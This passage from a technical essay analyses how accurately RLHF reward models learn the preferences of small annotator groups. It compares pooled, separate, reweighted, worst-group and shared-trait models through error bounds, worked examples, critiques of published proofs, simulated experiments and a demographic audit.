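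Suppose feature differences have d independent components, each with a variance of 1. Two groups' weight vectors lie a distance Δ apart, and the minority supplies a share s of the data. When annotators are nearly indifferent, each comparison carries a Fisher information of about 1/4 per feature. The expected squared errors for the minority are then

$$\text{own model: }\;\frac{4d}{N_u},\qquad \text{pooled model: }\;(1-s)^2\Delta^2+\frac{4ds}{N_u}$$

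The last term is the pooled model's own sampling error, with the total N written as N<sub>u</sub>/s. The minority's own model has the lower error when

$$N_u>\frac{4d}{(1-s)\,\Delta^2}$$

With Δ = 0.5 and s = 1%, the threshold is about 16 comparisons per feature, or about 1,600 comparisons if d = 100. When Δ = 0.5, the two groups' choice probabilities typically differ by about 12 percentage points.

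| Minority comparisons | Total comparisons | Squared error, own model | Squared error, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40,000 | 1.00 | 0.255 |
| 1,600 | 160,000 | 0.25 | 0.248 |
| 6,400 | 640,000 | 0.06 | 0.246 |

The threshold depends strongly on how much the groups disagree. The minority needs about 400 comparisons if Δ is 1 but about 6,500 if Δ is 0.25, because a pooled model that is only slightly wrong is harder to improve on. The minority's share has little effect. Increasing it from 1% to 20% raises the threshold from 16 to 20 comparisons per feature.

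With 4,096 features, the threshold is about 66,000 minority comparisons, or 6.6 million comparisons in total if the minority supplies 1% of the data. If only 20 directions matter, about 320 minority comparisons are enough. The approximation somewhat understates the separate model's variance in small samples. With fewer than about two comparisons per feature, the separate model can usually fit nearly random judgements perfectly, and its unrestricted estimate is then infinite.

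Uneven coverage also raises the threshold. The minority in the running example would need about 17 comparisons if they were evenly split between brevity and sentiment, but it needs about 87 because 95% of them are on brevity. It has 100, so its own model is only slightly better than the pooled one by squared error.

A developer can also combine the two models. At the threshold, the average of their weight vectors has about half the squared error of either, because the two errors are nearly unrelated. The best mixture depends on Δ, which is hard to estimate for a small group, but the developer could hold back some of the group's comparisons to choose the mixture. A shared representation also combines the groups' data, but by assuming that the groups value the same few traits in different proportions.

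### What reweighting can do

Another option is to keep one pooled model but count the minority's comparisons more heavily. If the minority receives a share w of the total weight in the fit, the fitted weights approach a blend with w in place of s. A larger w reduces the minority's pooling error but lets in more of the noise from the minority's few judgements. The table continues the case with d = 100, Δ = 0.5, and 400 minority comparisons out of 40,000.

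| Minority's share of the weight | Squared error, minority | Squared error, majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (plain pooling) | 0.255 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Giving minority comparisons moderately more weight makes the estimate slightly better for the minority. Giving the two groups equal total weight, a common correction called importance sampling or inverse-size weighting, makes the estimate worse for both. Each minority comparison then counts 99 times as much as a majority one, which raises the sampling variance to that of about 1,600 equally weighted comparisons, although the dataset has 40,000.

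Reweighting changes how much each group's errors count in the fit, but it adds no information about the minority. If a model has entirely separate parameters for each group, reweighting has no effect, because multiplying a group's loss by a constant does not change which parameters minimize it.

Experiments with image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) varied the strength of a correction in favour of minority groups. Average accuracy fell steadily as the correction grew, while worst-group accuracy was generally highest at a moderate strength. That optimum matches the paper's theory of balanced error, so it isn't direct evidence about variance.

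New labels do add information. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combined language-model annotations with a limited number of human ones, and directed the human annotation to where the language model was least accurate. In simulations, this improved the precision of estimates for the minority group most when both the group and the annotation budget were small. The paper used the method to estimate how groups annotate text and did not test it on reward models.

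### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. They build on direct preference optimization and add the group's name to the prompt. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) builds on the latter and normalizes rewards within each preference group instead of reweighting samples.)

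At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Both updates divide by the group's size to correct for small groups appearing less often.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest possible one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. The bound also contains the ratio of the dataset's size to the smallest group's size. For a 1% minority, guaranteeing a given gap takes 50 times as many steps as it would if the algorithm sampled two groups equally often. They also study a version with equal sampling but prefer the first version because it is more numerically stable. The guarantees for both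 versions concern the loss on the training data and don't limit how far a small group's sample may be from its real preferences.

They simulated two groups with 300 comparisons and compared the method with ordinary training and inverse-size weighting in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Worst-group result |
|---|---|
| Sizes 20:80, same distribution of responses | Slightly better than inverse-size weighting |
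| Equal sizes, different distributions | Better than ordinary training, which inverse-size weighting leaves unchanged |
| Sizes 20:80, different distributions | Clearly better than both |

So the method helps most when one group is harder to learn for reasons other than size. When the groups differed only in size, simple reweighting did almost as well.

In these main simulations, the two groups' features and weights swap coordinates together, so both groups give every response the same reward. The conflict comes from how the model represents the groups. An additional simulation swapped only the weights, so the groups actually disagreed about rewards. In that simulation, the version based on direct preference optimization still had the lowest worst-group reward error when the distributions differed. A version with a squared loss overfitted, with a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training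 with the same loss function but a higher reward error.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The squared-loss version improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. The algorithm put more weight on groups 2 and 5, which had done worst before this stage of training. These were Egypt and Japan, if the numbering follows the order the countries are listed in. Japan supplied the most data of the five, so the experiment provides good evidence about badly served groups but little evidence about small ones.

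A model can have a high loss on a group it serves well. If a minority splits 57 to 43 on brevity, even its exact reward function has a log loss of 0.68, barely below the 0.69 from predicting 50-50. If the majority splits 73 to 27, its exact reward function has a loss of 0.58. The majority's loss could then rise from 0.58 to 0.68 without changing the worst-group objective, even if the model already matched the minority's choice probabilities exactly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative, and offer a parameter that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

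*TPO* (2026) also objects that worst-group methods treat each group's distribution as fixed. If a minority's future prompts differ from those its annotators judged, the weights do not protect that group. The paper's proposed method also guards against changes in prompts and preferences within each group.

### When group membership is unknown

Training separate models and weighting groups both require knowing which comparisons came from the minority. *A-IPO* (2025) criticizes the group-based method from *No Preference Left Behind* for relying heavily on an accurate division into groups, and mistakes in that division harm small groups most.

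Suppose a clustering method puts 1% of each group's comparisons in the wrong group. The majority's 9,900 comparisons lose 99 and gain one from the minority, so its data barely changes. The minority's cluster gains those 99, so half of its data now comes from the majority. If those 99 are typical majority judgements, the cluster's fitted weights approach 0.65 on brevity and 0.35 on sentiment, and the policy chooses the concise response. An error rate of 0.4% is enough to reverse the choice. This is pooling error again, so more data does not remove it unless the clustering also improves.

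Such low error rates are hard to reach. Suppose a developer already knows both groups' exact rewards, and assigns each annotator to the group that makes their m choices more probable. If annotators are nearly indifferent, the chance of a wrong assignment is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt m}{4}\right)$$

With Δ = 0.5, the misplacement rate is 29% after 20 comparisons per annotator and 11% after 100. Reducing it to 1% takes about 350. The misplaced annotators also aren't typical, because their choices happened to resemble the other group's.

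Taking the groups' sizes into account keeps majority annotators from filling the small cluster. But when one annotator in 100 belongs to the minority, 20 comparisons are almost never enough evidence to overcome those odds, so the rule would correctly identify only about one in 5,000 minority annotators. Treating membership as a probability would avoid all-or-nothing assignments, but the evidence about each person would be just as weak.

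In the Tulu2-7B experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues' method had assigned every user to the correct group after the fourth round, but the two groups were the same size and GPT-4 followed opposite instructions for each. Real annotators are harder to separate. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups. The groups' reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, and a single pooled model predicted 52.1%. All three results are close to chance, and Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

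Some methods estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of which group they belong to. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its annotators. It rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to the judgements of a sizeable remainder. The trained Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality, rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. A general benchmark can't show whether the annotators given less weight were careless or belonged to a minority whose comparisons were already scarce.

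## Learning shared traits from other groups' data

A shared representation is a compromise between training a separate reward model for each group and training one on pooled data. The developer assumes that every group's preferences depend on the same few traits. The developer learns those traits from everyone's comparisons, then uses each group's own comparisons to learn how much that group values each trait.

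### Traits and weights

In the linear setting, the assumption is that

$$\theta_u=\mathbf B\,w_u$$

The matrix **B** (unrelated to B, the limit on length) has d rows and K columns. Each column is a trait, meaning a set of weights on all d features. The vector w<sub>u</sub> contains the group's weight on each of the K traits, and K is usually much smaller than d.

Suppose that in many groups, people who like positive replies also like exclamation marks and being addressed by name. A shared model can then represent all three preferences as a single trait, such as warmth. If the minority has only judged pairs of replies that differ in sentiment, the model still uses other groups' data to predict whether the minority likes exclamation marks. That prediction will be wrong if the minority likes positive replies but finds exclamation marks irritating.

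With 20 groups, 4,096 features and five traits, separate models have 81,920 weights in total. The shared model has 20,480 weights in **B**, which all N comparisons help to estimate, plus five for each group, or 100 in total. Once **B** is accurate, a minority with 100 comparisons has to estimate only five weights, and its comparisons have to cover only five directions, instead of 4,096 in each case.

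Mukherjee and colleagues build this model, SharedRep-RLHF, from two layers on top of a frozen language model. A linear layer turns the d features into K trait scores, and one output neuron per group weights those scores. A group's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so two groups with opposite tastes need different traits. Mukherjee and colleagues fit both layers to all the comparisons by maximum likelihood. In the separate models they compare it with, each group's neuron takes the d features directly as input.

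K determines how much the groups share. If K is 1, every group's only weight is 1, and the result is the pooled model. If K is at least the number of groups, each group's weight vector can have its own column in **B**, and the best fit is the same as fitting separate models. Mukherjee and colleagues use two groups in their two main experiments and set K to 2 or 16. With fixed features, exact maximum likelihood would therefore give the same rewards as separate models, and any gain must come from something else, such as the path gradient descent takes or when training stops.

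### How much error to expect

Two errors remain in a shared model. The developer has to learn the traits, which takes K × d numbers from all N comparisons, and each group's weights, which take K numbers from its own N<sub>u</sub>. If the groups are diverse enough to reveal every trait, and U is the number of groups, one would expect a squared error of roughly

$$\frac{K(d+U)}{N}+\frac{K}{N_u}$$

Only the part for the traits shrinks when other groups supply more data. The error in the group's weights still falls as √(K/N<sub>u</sub>).

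Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a bound of this kind. They build on work by Du, Tripuraneni and others, who had shown for linear representations and squared loss that a diverse set of tasks makes a shared representation much easier to learn. Park and colleagues extend the idea to comparisons and to traits that need not be linear. They treat each user as a group of one, fit the traits and weights together, and choose a policy pessimistically. In this setting, with high probability,

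$$\mathrm{Loss}_u(\hat\pi_u)\;\le\;c\,C_u\sqrt{\frac{K\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}+\frac{K+\log(U/\delta)}{N_u}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here c contains the constants and the factors that depend on the range of rewards. C<sub>u</sub> measures how well the user's comparisons cover the best policy's responses, as the coverage norm does. 𝒩 measures the size of the family of reward models, and for linear traits its logarithm is of order K(d + U), up to a logarithmic factor. B bounds the length of the users' weight vectors, and λ can be any positive number.

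For a new user whose comparisons weren't used to learn the traits, Park and colleagues freeze the traits and fit only the user's K weights. The bound is almost the same, with log(1/δ) in place of log(U/δ).

Park and colleagues also prove that the dependence on N<sub>u</sub> is unavoidable. If K is above 6 and each user has enough comparisons, every method has a loss of at least a constant times √(K/N<sub>u</sub>) on some problem. The proof adapts the lower bound by Zhu and colleagues, with K in place of d. A developer who knew the traits exactly would still have to learn the group's K weights, and other groups' comparisons contain no information about those weights. For linear traits, their upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √K, and they leave the gap open.

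Learning the traits can easily be harder than learning a group's weights on them. With 4,096 features, five traits and 20 groups, the model has 20,580 parameters, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons has fewer comparisons than parameters. By the rough formula above, if a minority has 100 comparisons, the total across all groups must exceed 400,000 before the minority's own weights become the main source of error.

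Park and colleagues state their result only for users who all supply the same number of comparisons, though they write that it extends to unequal numbers. Their diversity condition also requires the smallest squared singular value of the matrix of users' weights to be at least of order U/K, which means that each direction in the space of traits gets a reasonable share of the users. A trait that only 1% of people care about does not meet this condition unless the constant in the bound is very small.

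Another of their methods sorts users into clusters and fits one set of weights to each. The proven bound on the loss from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user. It covers the total loss over all users, so a small cluster could account for much of that loss.

### Does a small group learn at everyone's rate?

Mukherjee and colleagues claim a stronger result. By their Lemma 3.3, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's estimate satisfies

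$$\|\hat{\mathbf B}\hat w_u-\mathbf B w_u\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}+\lambda B^2}$$

Σ is the covariance of everyone's comparisons. This bound replaces N<sub>u</sub> with N and Σ<sub>u</sub> with Σ in the confidence bound for a single group. If it were true, a group with 1% of the data would have a reward estimate as accurate as one based on all the data, even in directions its members had never judged.

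The lemma fails for a group with no comparisons. The group's weights do not appear in the likelihood, so any weights fit equally well. Suppose the two traits are brevity and sentiment, the developer knows them exactly, and the group's true weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate could be 1 and 0. If everyone else's comparisons are evenly split between the two traits, the error on the lemma's left side is 0.7, regardless of the number of comparisons. With λ = 1/N, as Mukherjee and colleagues recommend, the right side falls towards zero as N grows.

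The lemma would still fail if it required at least one comparison from each group. One comparison has two possible outcomes, so when the traits are known, it can lead to at most two estimates of the group's weights. Those two estimates cannot be close to every set of weights the group might have.

The running example also contradicts the claimed rate. It has two groups, so with K = 2 the shared fit gives the minority the same estimate as fitting its own 100 comparisons alone. The standard error of the sentiment weight stays at 0.89 whether the majority supplies 9,900 comparisons or 9.9 million.

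The mistake is in the treatment of the noise. Write e<sub>u</sub> for the error in group u's estimate. As in the proof for a single group, x<sub>i</sub> is the feature difference in comparison i and y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> is the noise in the annotator's choice. When several groups are fitted together, the noise term is

$$\frac1N\sum_{u}\sum_{i\in u}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}e_u$$

In the double sum, each group's comparisons multiply that group's own error vector. Mukherjee and colleagues rewrite the sum as one inner product of the noise from all N comparisons and a single vector e<sub>u</sub>, which is valid only if every group has the same error. They then treat the squared errors on the other side of the inequality the same way.

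Keeping the error vectors separate leads to a bound on an average over groups. Up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on γ and δ,

$$\sum_u\frac{N_u}{N}\,\|e_u\|_{\Sigma_u}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{K(d+U)}{N}$$

The average squared error falls as N grows, but it weights each group by its number of comparisons. A group with 1% of the data could have a squared error 100 times the average without violating the bound. Dividing the bound by the group's share of the data replaces N with N<sub>u</sub> and limits the group's squared error to about K(d + U)/N<sub>u</sub>, which is no better than the d/N<sub>u</sub> from its own data. Any improvement for a small group requires a further assumption about how its traits overlap with other groups' traits, which Lemma 3.3 does not include.

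The lemma was also used to justify subtracting the same uncertainty term from every group's estimated reward. In the running example, a term based on 10,000 comparisons is about ten times too small for a group that supplied 100.

### The claimed advantage over separate models

Theorem 3.4 in the same paper compares the policies that result from the two ways of estimating a group's reward. Both policies are pessimistic. If they differ, Mukherjee and colleagues claim that, with high probability,

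$$\mathrm{Loss}_u(\hat\pi_{\text{separate}})-\mathrm{Loss}_u(\hat\pi_{\text{shared}})\;\ge\;\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u-2\eta\,\bar\kappa$$

Here ρ<sub>min</sub> is the probability of the rarest prompt, η is the right side of Lemma 3.3, and κ̄ is the average coverage norm of the separate policy's responses, measured with everyone's comparisons. They argue that the subtracted term vanishes as N grows and leaves a constant advantage for sharing. That advantage depends on

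$$\xi_u=\inf_{\mathbf B,\,w}\;\max_x\;\min_{y\ne y'}\;\big|\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big)^{\top}\mathbf B w\big|$$

Each possible reward model has a prompt on which the gap between the two responses closest in reward is largest. ξ<sub>u</sub> is the smallest such gap across all possible reward models, and the theorem assumes that it is positive.

But ξ<sub>u</sub> is always zero, so the theorem's assumption can never hold. The only restriction on **B** is that no column may be longer than the constant B, so the class includes the matrix of zeros, which gives every response the same reward. With ξ<sub>u</sub> = 0, the inequality would only limit how much worse the shared policy can be, and that limit would still depend on Lemma 3.3.

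Excluding the zero matrix would not help, because matrices close to zero make ξ<sub>u</sub> arbitrarily small. A developer could require reward weights of some minimum length, but the proof has another gap. It shows that a quantity is at least zero and at least a number x, then concludes that it is at least |x|, which does not follow when x is negative.

The version that Mukherjee and colleagues published at AAAI in 2026 repeats both results as Lemma 2 and Theorem 1, with the same bounds and definition of ξ<sub>u</sub>. It refers readers to the extended version for the proofs. Sharing traits may still help small groups, and Park and colleagues' results explain how it could. But this work does not validly prove either the rate in N or a guaranteed advantage over separate models.

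### When nobody else has the trait

How much a small group gains depends on who else values the same traits. The simplified setting from the previous section makes this precise, provided that the groups' weights can take any value. If the model has the right number of traits and the sample is large, the expected squared error for group u is about

$$\frac{4K}{N_u}+4(d-K)\,w_u^{\top}S^{-1}w_u,\qquad S=\sum_v N_v\,w_vw_v^{\top}$$

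The matrix S measures the evidence about each trait, weighting each group v by its number of comparisons. If many people value the minority's traits, S is large in the relevant directions and the error in the traits is small. If the minority values a trait that no other group values, w<sub>u</sub><sup>⊤</sup>S<sup>−1</sup>w<sub>u</sub> is exactly 1/N<sub>u</sub>, and the total is 4d/N<sub>u</sub>, the same as for a separate model.

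In one example, a minority group supplies 400 of 40,000 comparisons, and there are 100 features and five traits. Each of the other groups values only one trait. The remaining 39,600 comparisons come from groups that value the first four traits, with 9,900 for each trait. All groups' weight vectors have the same length, and half of the minority's squared weight is on the fifth trait.

| Other groups' comparisons from people who value the fifth trait | Error from the minority's own weights | Error from learning the traits | Total squared error |
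|---|---|---|---|
| 7,920 (20%) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 396 (1%) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For comparison, the minority's own model has a squared error of 1.00. The pooled model in the previous section, where the groups' weight vectors were 0.5 apart, has a squared error of 0.255. Sharing traits gives a much lower error than either when the minority's traits are common in the other groups' data, but the pooled model would be more accurate when only 1% of those data come from people with the fifth trait.

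This calculation assumes that the model keeps the fifth trait. If K is too small, maximum likelihood keeps the traits that explain the most comparisons. Suppose there are three groups and three features: brevity, sentiment and formality. One group supplies 6,000 comparisons and cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1. Another supplies 3,900 and cares only about formality, also with a weight of 1. The minority supplies 100 and has its usual weights of 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on sentiment. Each group's comparisons test every feature equally.

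With K = 2, the fit must drop one direction. When choices are nearly random, dropping a feature worsens the fit roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons multiplied by the squared weight. This product is 3,900 for formality and 49 for sentiment, so the learned traits are almost exactly brevity and formality. The minority's fitted weights are then about 0.30 on brevity and 0.001 on sentiment. A policy trained on them would choose the concise response, as with the pooled model, and more data in the same proportions would not change this. The minority would have to supply about 12,000 comparisons, more than the other two groups together, before the fit dropped formality instead.

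Because the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the reward model has to represent the minority's preferences as a weighted average of the two learned traits, brevity and formality. The closest average puts a weight of about 0.65 on brevity and 0.35 on formality. The model would then score responses as if the group cared about formality, which it does not, and were indifferent to sentiment, which matters most to the group.

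Giving the three groups equal total weight in the fit does not fix the problem. With unrestricted weights, the minority's estimate would be about 0.47 on brevity and 0.15 on sentiment, and the policy would still choose the concise response. Raising K to 3 preserves sentiment, but with three groups that amounts to fitting separate models, so the minority's estimate again depends only on its own 100 comparisons.

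A developer who chooses K by prediction accuracy on held-out comparisons may never notice the missing trait. Adding sentiment would lower the average log loss by only about 0.0006, because 99% of the comparisons come from people who do not care about it. Checking the minority's held-out comparisons separately would show a larger improvement, about 0.06 per comparison, but a small group may have too few comparisons to measure that improvement reliably.

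### How much diversity is enough?

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks which populations of users allow a shared model to learn efficiently. The users' weights need only distinguish changes to the traits that would alter some user's best response, which is a weaker condition than revealing every trait. It is enough for the average of w<sub>u</sub>w<sub>u</sub><sup>⊤</sup> over users to have full rank. Two groups can therefore reveal at most two traits this way, and five traits need at least five groups with linearly independent weights.

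In Kang's online setting, the model keeps collecting comparisons and updating its policy. Regret is the reward lost by giving each user the top-ranked response instead of that user's best one. Under the diversity condition, total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. Without that condition, it grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad class of methods. Kang therefore describes user diversity as necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

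The paper's other assumptions guarantee its diversity condition, so the claim that the condition is necessary is vacuous. Kang assumes that the class of possible reward models is compact and that each user's best response beats every alternative by at least some fixed margin. If diversity failed, there would be a sequence of pairs of models that became impossible to tell apart while still recommending different responses. By compactness, the sequence would have a limit in which two models gave every user identical rewards but different best responses. The fixed margin rules that out, so the condition always holds and the logarithmic lower bound never applies. This also explains why the paper's theorem for a fixed dataset needs no separate diversity condition.

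Kang's simulations also do not test whether the diversity condition is necessary. In the online experiment, ten simulated users had preferences built from ten traits, and each had 100 prompts with 100 possible responses. Nearly all the regret over 400,000 rounds came early. The experiment used one problem that satisfied the diversity condition, ran it once at each of three settings, and included no population that lacked the condition.

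Even when the condition holds, the model may serve a small group poorly. Full rank requires only that somebody values each trait, even if few people do. The regret is also an average over users, weighted by how often they appear, so mistakes for a group with 1% of the interactions get 1% of the weight.

An error bound for a minority should instead hold for each person or group. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) obtain such bounds for a related problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They arrange users' scores in a table with one row per user and one column per item. They assume that a few hidden features of the items mostly explain the scores, though each user can respond to those features differently, and possibly nonlinearly. The table is then approximately low-rank, meaning a few patterns nearly reproduce it, so one user's comparisons help estimate other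 users' scores.

Fan and colleagues use a penalty that favours low rank instead of fixing the number of traits. They apply it to the table of choice probabilities rather than to the scores, because this lets them control the error in every entry and not only the average. They then remove the bias that the penalty introduces and compute confidence intervals for individual users' scores and rankings. They tested the method on synthetic data and viewing data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and suggest that it could extend to reward models.

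To get these results, Fan and colleagues assume that all users compare pairs at similar rates, with the lowest rate at least a fixed fraction of the highest, however large the dataset is. Their method greatly reduces how many comparisons it needs from each user when everyone supplies only a few, but it does not address a group that supplies far fewer than the rest.

Kang notes that experiments on shared-trait reward models have had mixed results. Some researchers report that personalised models beat models that ignore differences between users. Others, including Rezk and colleagues in 2025, find that the simpler models often do as well or better, both at predicting people's choices and in the quality of the trained model's responses.

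## What experiments show about group size and reward quality

Mukherjee and colleagues ran three experiments with simulated groups, in which the minority supplied between 1% and 20% of the comparisons. They fitted both separate and shared reward models at each share, so the results show how a small group fares as its share shrinks. Evidence about real groups is less direct because people who audit existing reward models rarely know who supplied the training comparisons.

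### Simulated groups judging film reviews

In each experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues randomly divided a dataset between a majority and a minority and replaced each group's annotators with a formula. The formula gave every response a "gold" score, and the higher-scoring response in a pair counted as preferred. After fitting the reward models, they trained one policy for both groups with the max-min objective and reported each group's average gold score on new prompts. As an upper bound, they trained another max-min policy directly on the gold scores.

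In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, completes IMDb film reviews from their first few words. The majority's score measures only conciseness, while the minority's gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness, as in the running example.

| Minority's share | Minority score, separate models | Minority score, shared representation | Majority score, separate models | Majority score, shared representation |
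|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Ceiling | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

With separate models, the minority's score falls steadily as its share shrinks. The shared representation does better at every share, and scores higher at 1% than separate models do at 20%.

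Most of the shared representation's advantage comes from shorter responses. The majority's score is the average conciseness, so subtracting 30% of it from the minority's score and dividing by 0.7 gives the average sentiment, if both scores use the same measure of conciseness. With separate models, average sentiment is 0.65 at minority shares of 1% and 5%, 0.67 at 10% and 0.74 at 20%. The ceiling is 0.79. With the shared representation, it is 0.68 at 1% and 0.71 at 20%. Conciseness accounts for about three quarters of the advantage at a share of 1%. At 20%, it accounts for the whole advantage, and the shared representation's responses are slightly less positive than those from separate models.

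That agrees with the theory of shared traits, since the majority's comparisons contain information about conciseness but none about how much the minority values sentiment. However, with two groups and two traits, an exact fit would only do as well as separate models, so the improvement is probably related to how the models trained.

Part of the minority's low score could come from unfinished training rather than sampling error, because a small group's data provides few training updates. Mukherjee and colleagues report group sizes for this experiment as shares, not counts, but IMDb's training set has 25,000 reviews. If each review supplied one comparison, a 1% minority would have 250, which fit into a single batch of 512. A reward model trained on those alone would get five updates in five passes through the data, while a layer shared by both groups would get about 245.

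Mukherjee and colleagues also plot a version in which the majority likes positive reviews and the minority likes concise ones. In that version, with separate models, the two groups score about equally only once the minority share reaches about 20%. That threshold is not general, since separate models in the table above give the minority a higher score than the majority even at 1%. The two groups' scores also measure different things, so equal scores need not mean that a policy serves both groups equally well.

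### Simulated groups judging maths answers and dialogue

The second experiment uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gives the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority gives it to Socratic, step-by-step explanation.

| Minority's share | Minority score, separate models | Minority score, shared representation | Majority score, separate models |
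|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 |
| Ceiling | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.784 |

Separate models work better for the minority when its share is 15% or 20%, and they do worse at 5% than at 1%. With the shared representation, the minority's score falls slightly as its share grows. More data should not make an estimate worse on average, so something besides group size must affect these scores.

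The groups' opposing preferences are one likely influence. The majority wants short answers and the minority long ones, so a policy that suits one group tends to serve the other poorly. When the minority's share is 5%, separate models give the minority its lowest score and the majority its highest. The reward model may have overestimated the minority's reward, which would make max-min training favour the majority.

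Chance probably affects these scores too. Mukherjee and colleagues report margins of 0.002 to 0.004 for them, yet the minority's score drops by 0.10 as its share rises from 1% to 5%. Those margins may cover only differences between one policy's responses, not differences between training runs.

The abstract's headline result, a gain of up to 20% in win rate, comes from this unusual point. At a minority share of 5%, judged by the minority's score, the shared representation's responses beat the ceiling policy's 25.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for separate models. But separate models had a win rate of 19.9% at a share of 1%, with a fifth as many minority comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried several numbers of traits in each experiment, and on IMDb they chose the number using the same kinds of scores that they report. Separate models have no such setting, so this choice may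 slightly favour the shared representation.

The third experiment, on dialogue, has a reported dataset size of 10,000 rows, so minority shares of 1% and 10% correspond to about 100 and 1,000 comparisons. The minority cares only about helpfulness, while the majority's score is 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness. With separate models, the minority scores −0.038 with 100 comparisons and −0.057 with 1,000, each with a margin of 0.024. The ceiling is 0.032, with a margin of 0.038. Ten times as much data made no visible difference, but there was hardly any room for improvement.

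When the minority's share is 1%, the shared representation raises the minority's dialogue score to 0.017 and lowers the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The minority's win rate is 34% with the shared representation and 33% with separate models. This experiment is too noisy to provide much evidence about group size or shared traits.

### Comparing the results with the confidence bound

Increasing the minority's share from 1% to 20% gives it 20 times as many comparisons, which should make its confidence bound about 4.5 times narrower. On IMDb, the gap between separate models and the ceiling shrinks by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.218 to 0.135. If it had shrunk by the same factor as the bound, the minority's score at a 20% share would be about 0.76 instead of 0.67. The gap in sentiment alone shrinks by a factor of about 2.6, mostly as the share rises from 10% to 20%.

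These results don't contradict the theory, because a policy's score is a poor measure of the error in a reward estimate. Many errors never change which response ranks first, and the score also depends on how the policy balances the two groups. On IMDb, the majority supplies at least 80% of the comparisons and has its own reward model, yet at every share its score is further below its ceiling than the minority's, which a shortage of majority comparisons can't explain. The ceiling is also a max-min compromise, so the distance from it is not the per-group loss.

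Pretrained features could also make the score less sensitive to the number of comparisons. GPT-2 learned about positive and negative wording before it saw any comparisons, so a few hundred may be enough to find roughly the right direction. But if the gold sentiment score can't be computed exactly from its features, part of the gap will remain no matter how much data the minority supplies. The simulated annotators also never choose at random, so each of their comparisons is more informative than the theory assumes.

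The experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of comparisons or of their coverage. When the total is fixed, a larger minority means a smaller majority, and the number of training updates may change too. Because the division into groups is random, both groups judge the same kinds of pairs, so the minority never has the lopsided coverage of the running example.

A cleaner experiment would keep the majority's data fixed and independently vary the minority's number of comparisons (from 100 to 6,400) and the proportion of its pairs that test sentiment (5% or 50%). Simulated annotators would choose with Bradley–Terry noise, every reward model would train until it stopped improving, and the researchers would repeat each condition with many random seeds. They would measure errors in predicted reward differences directly, then train a policy for the minority alone to see how much worse those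 errors make it.

For such an experiment, the theory predicts that once samples are large enough, four times as many comparisons should halve the error at either level of coverage. With the running example's two features, the lopsided mix should need about five times as many comparisons as an even split to be equally accurate at predicting the choice between a positive response and a concise one. If these predictions failed even with fixed features and fully trained models, the linear theory would be a poor guide to practice.

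### Audits of reward models by demographic group

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. The main test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys and the answers of 60 groups. For each question, Elle calculated a reward for every possible answer, converted the rewards into probabilities, and scored how closely these matched each group's answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

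Overall agreement depended mostly on the reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM's respondents as a whole. But the models ranked the survey groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and agreed best with people from the American South who had less formal education. Adding a description of the group to the prompt did not reliably improve agreement.

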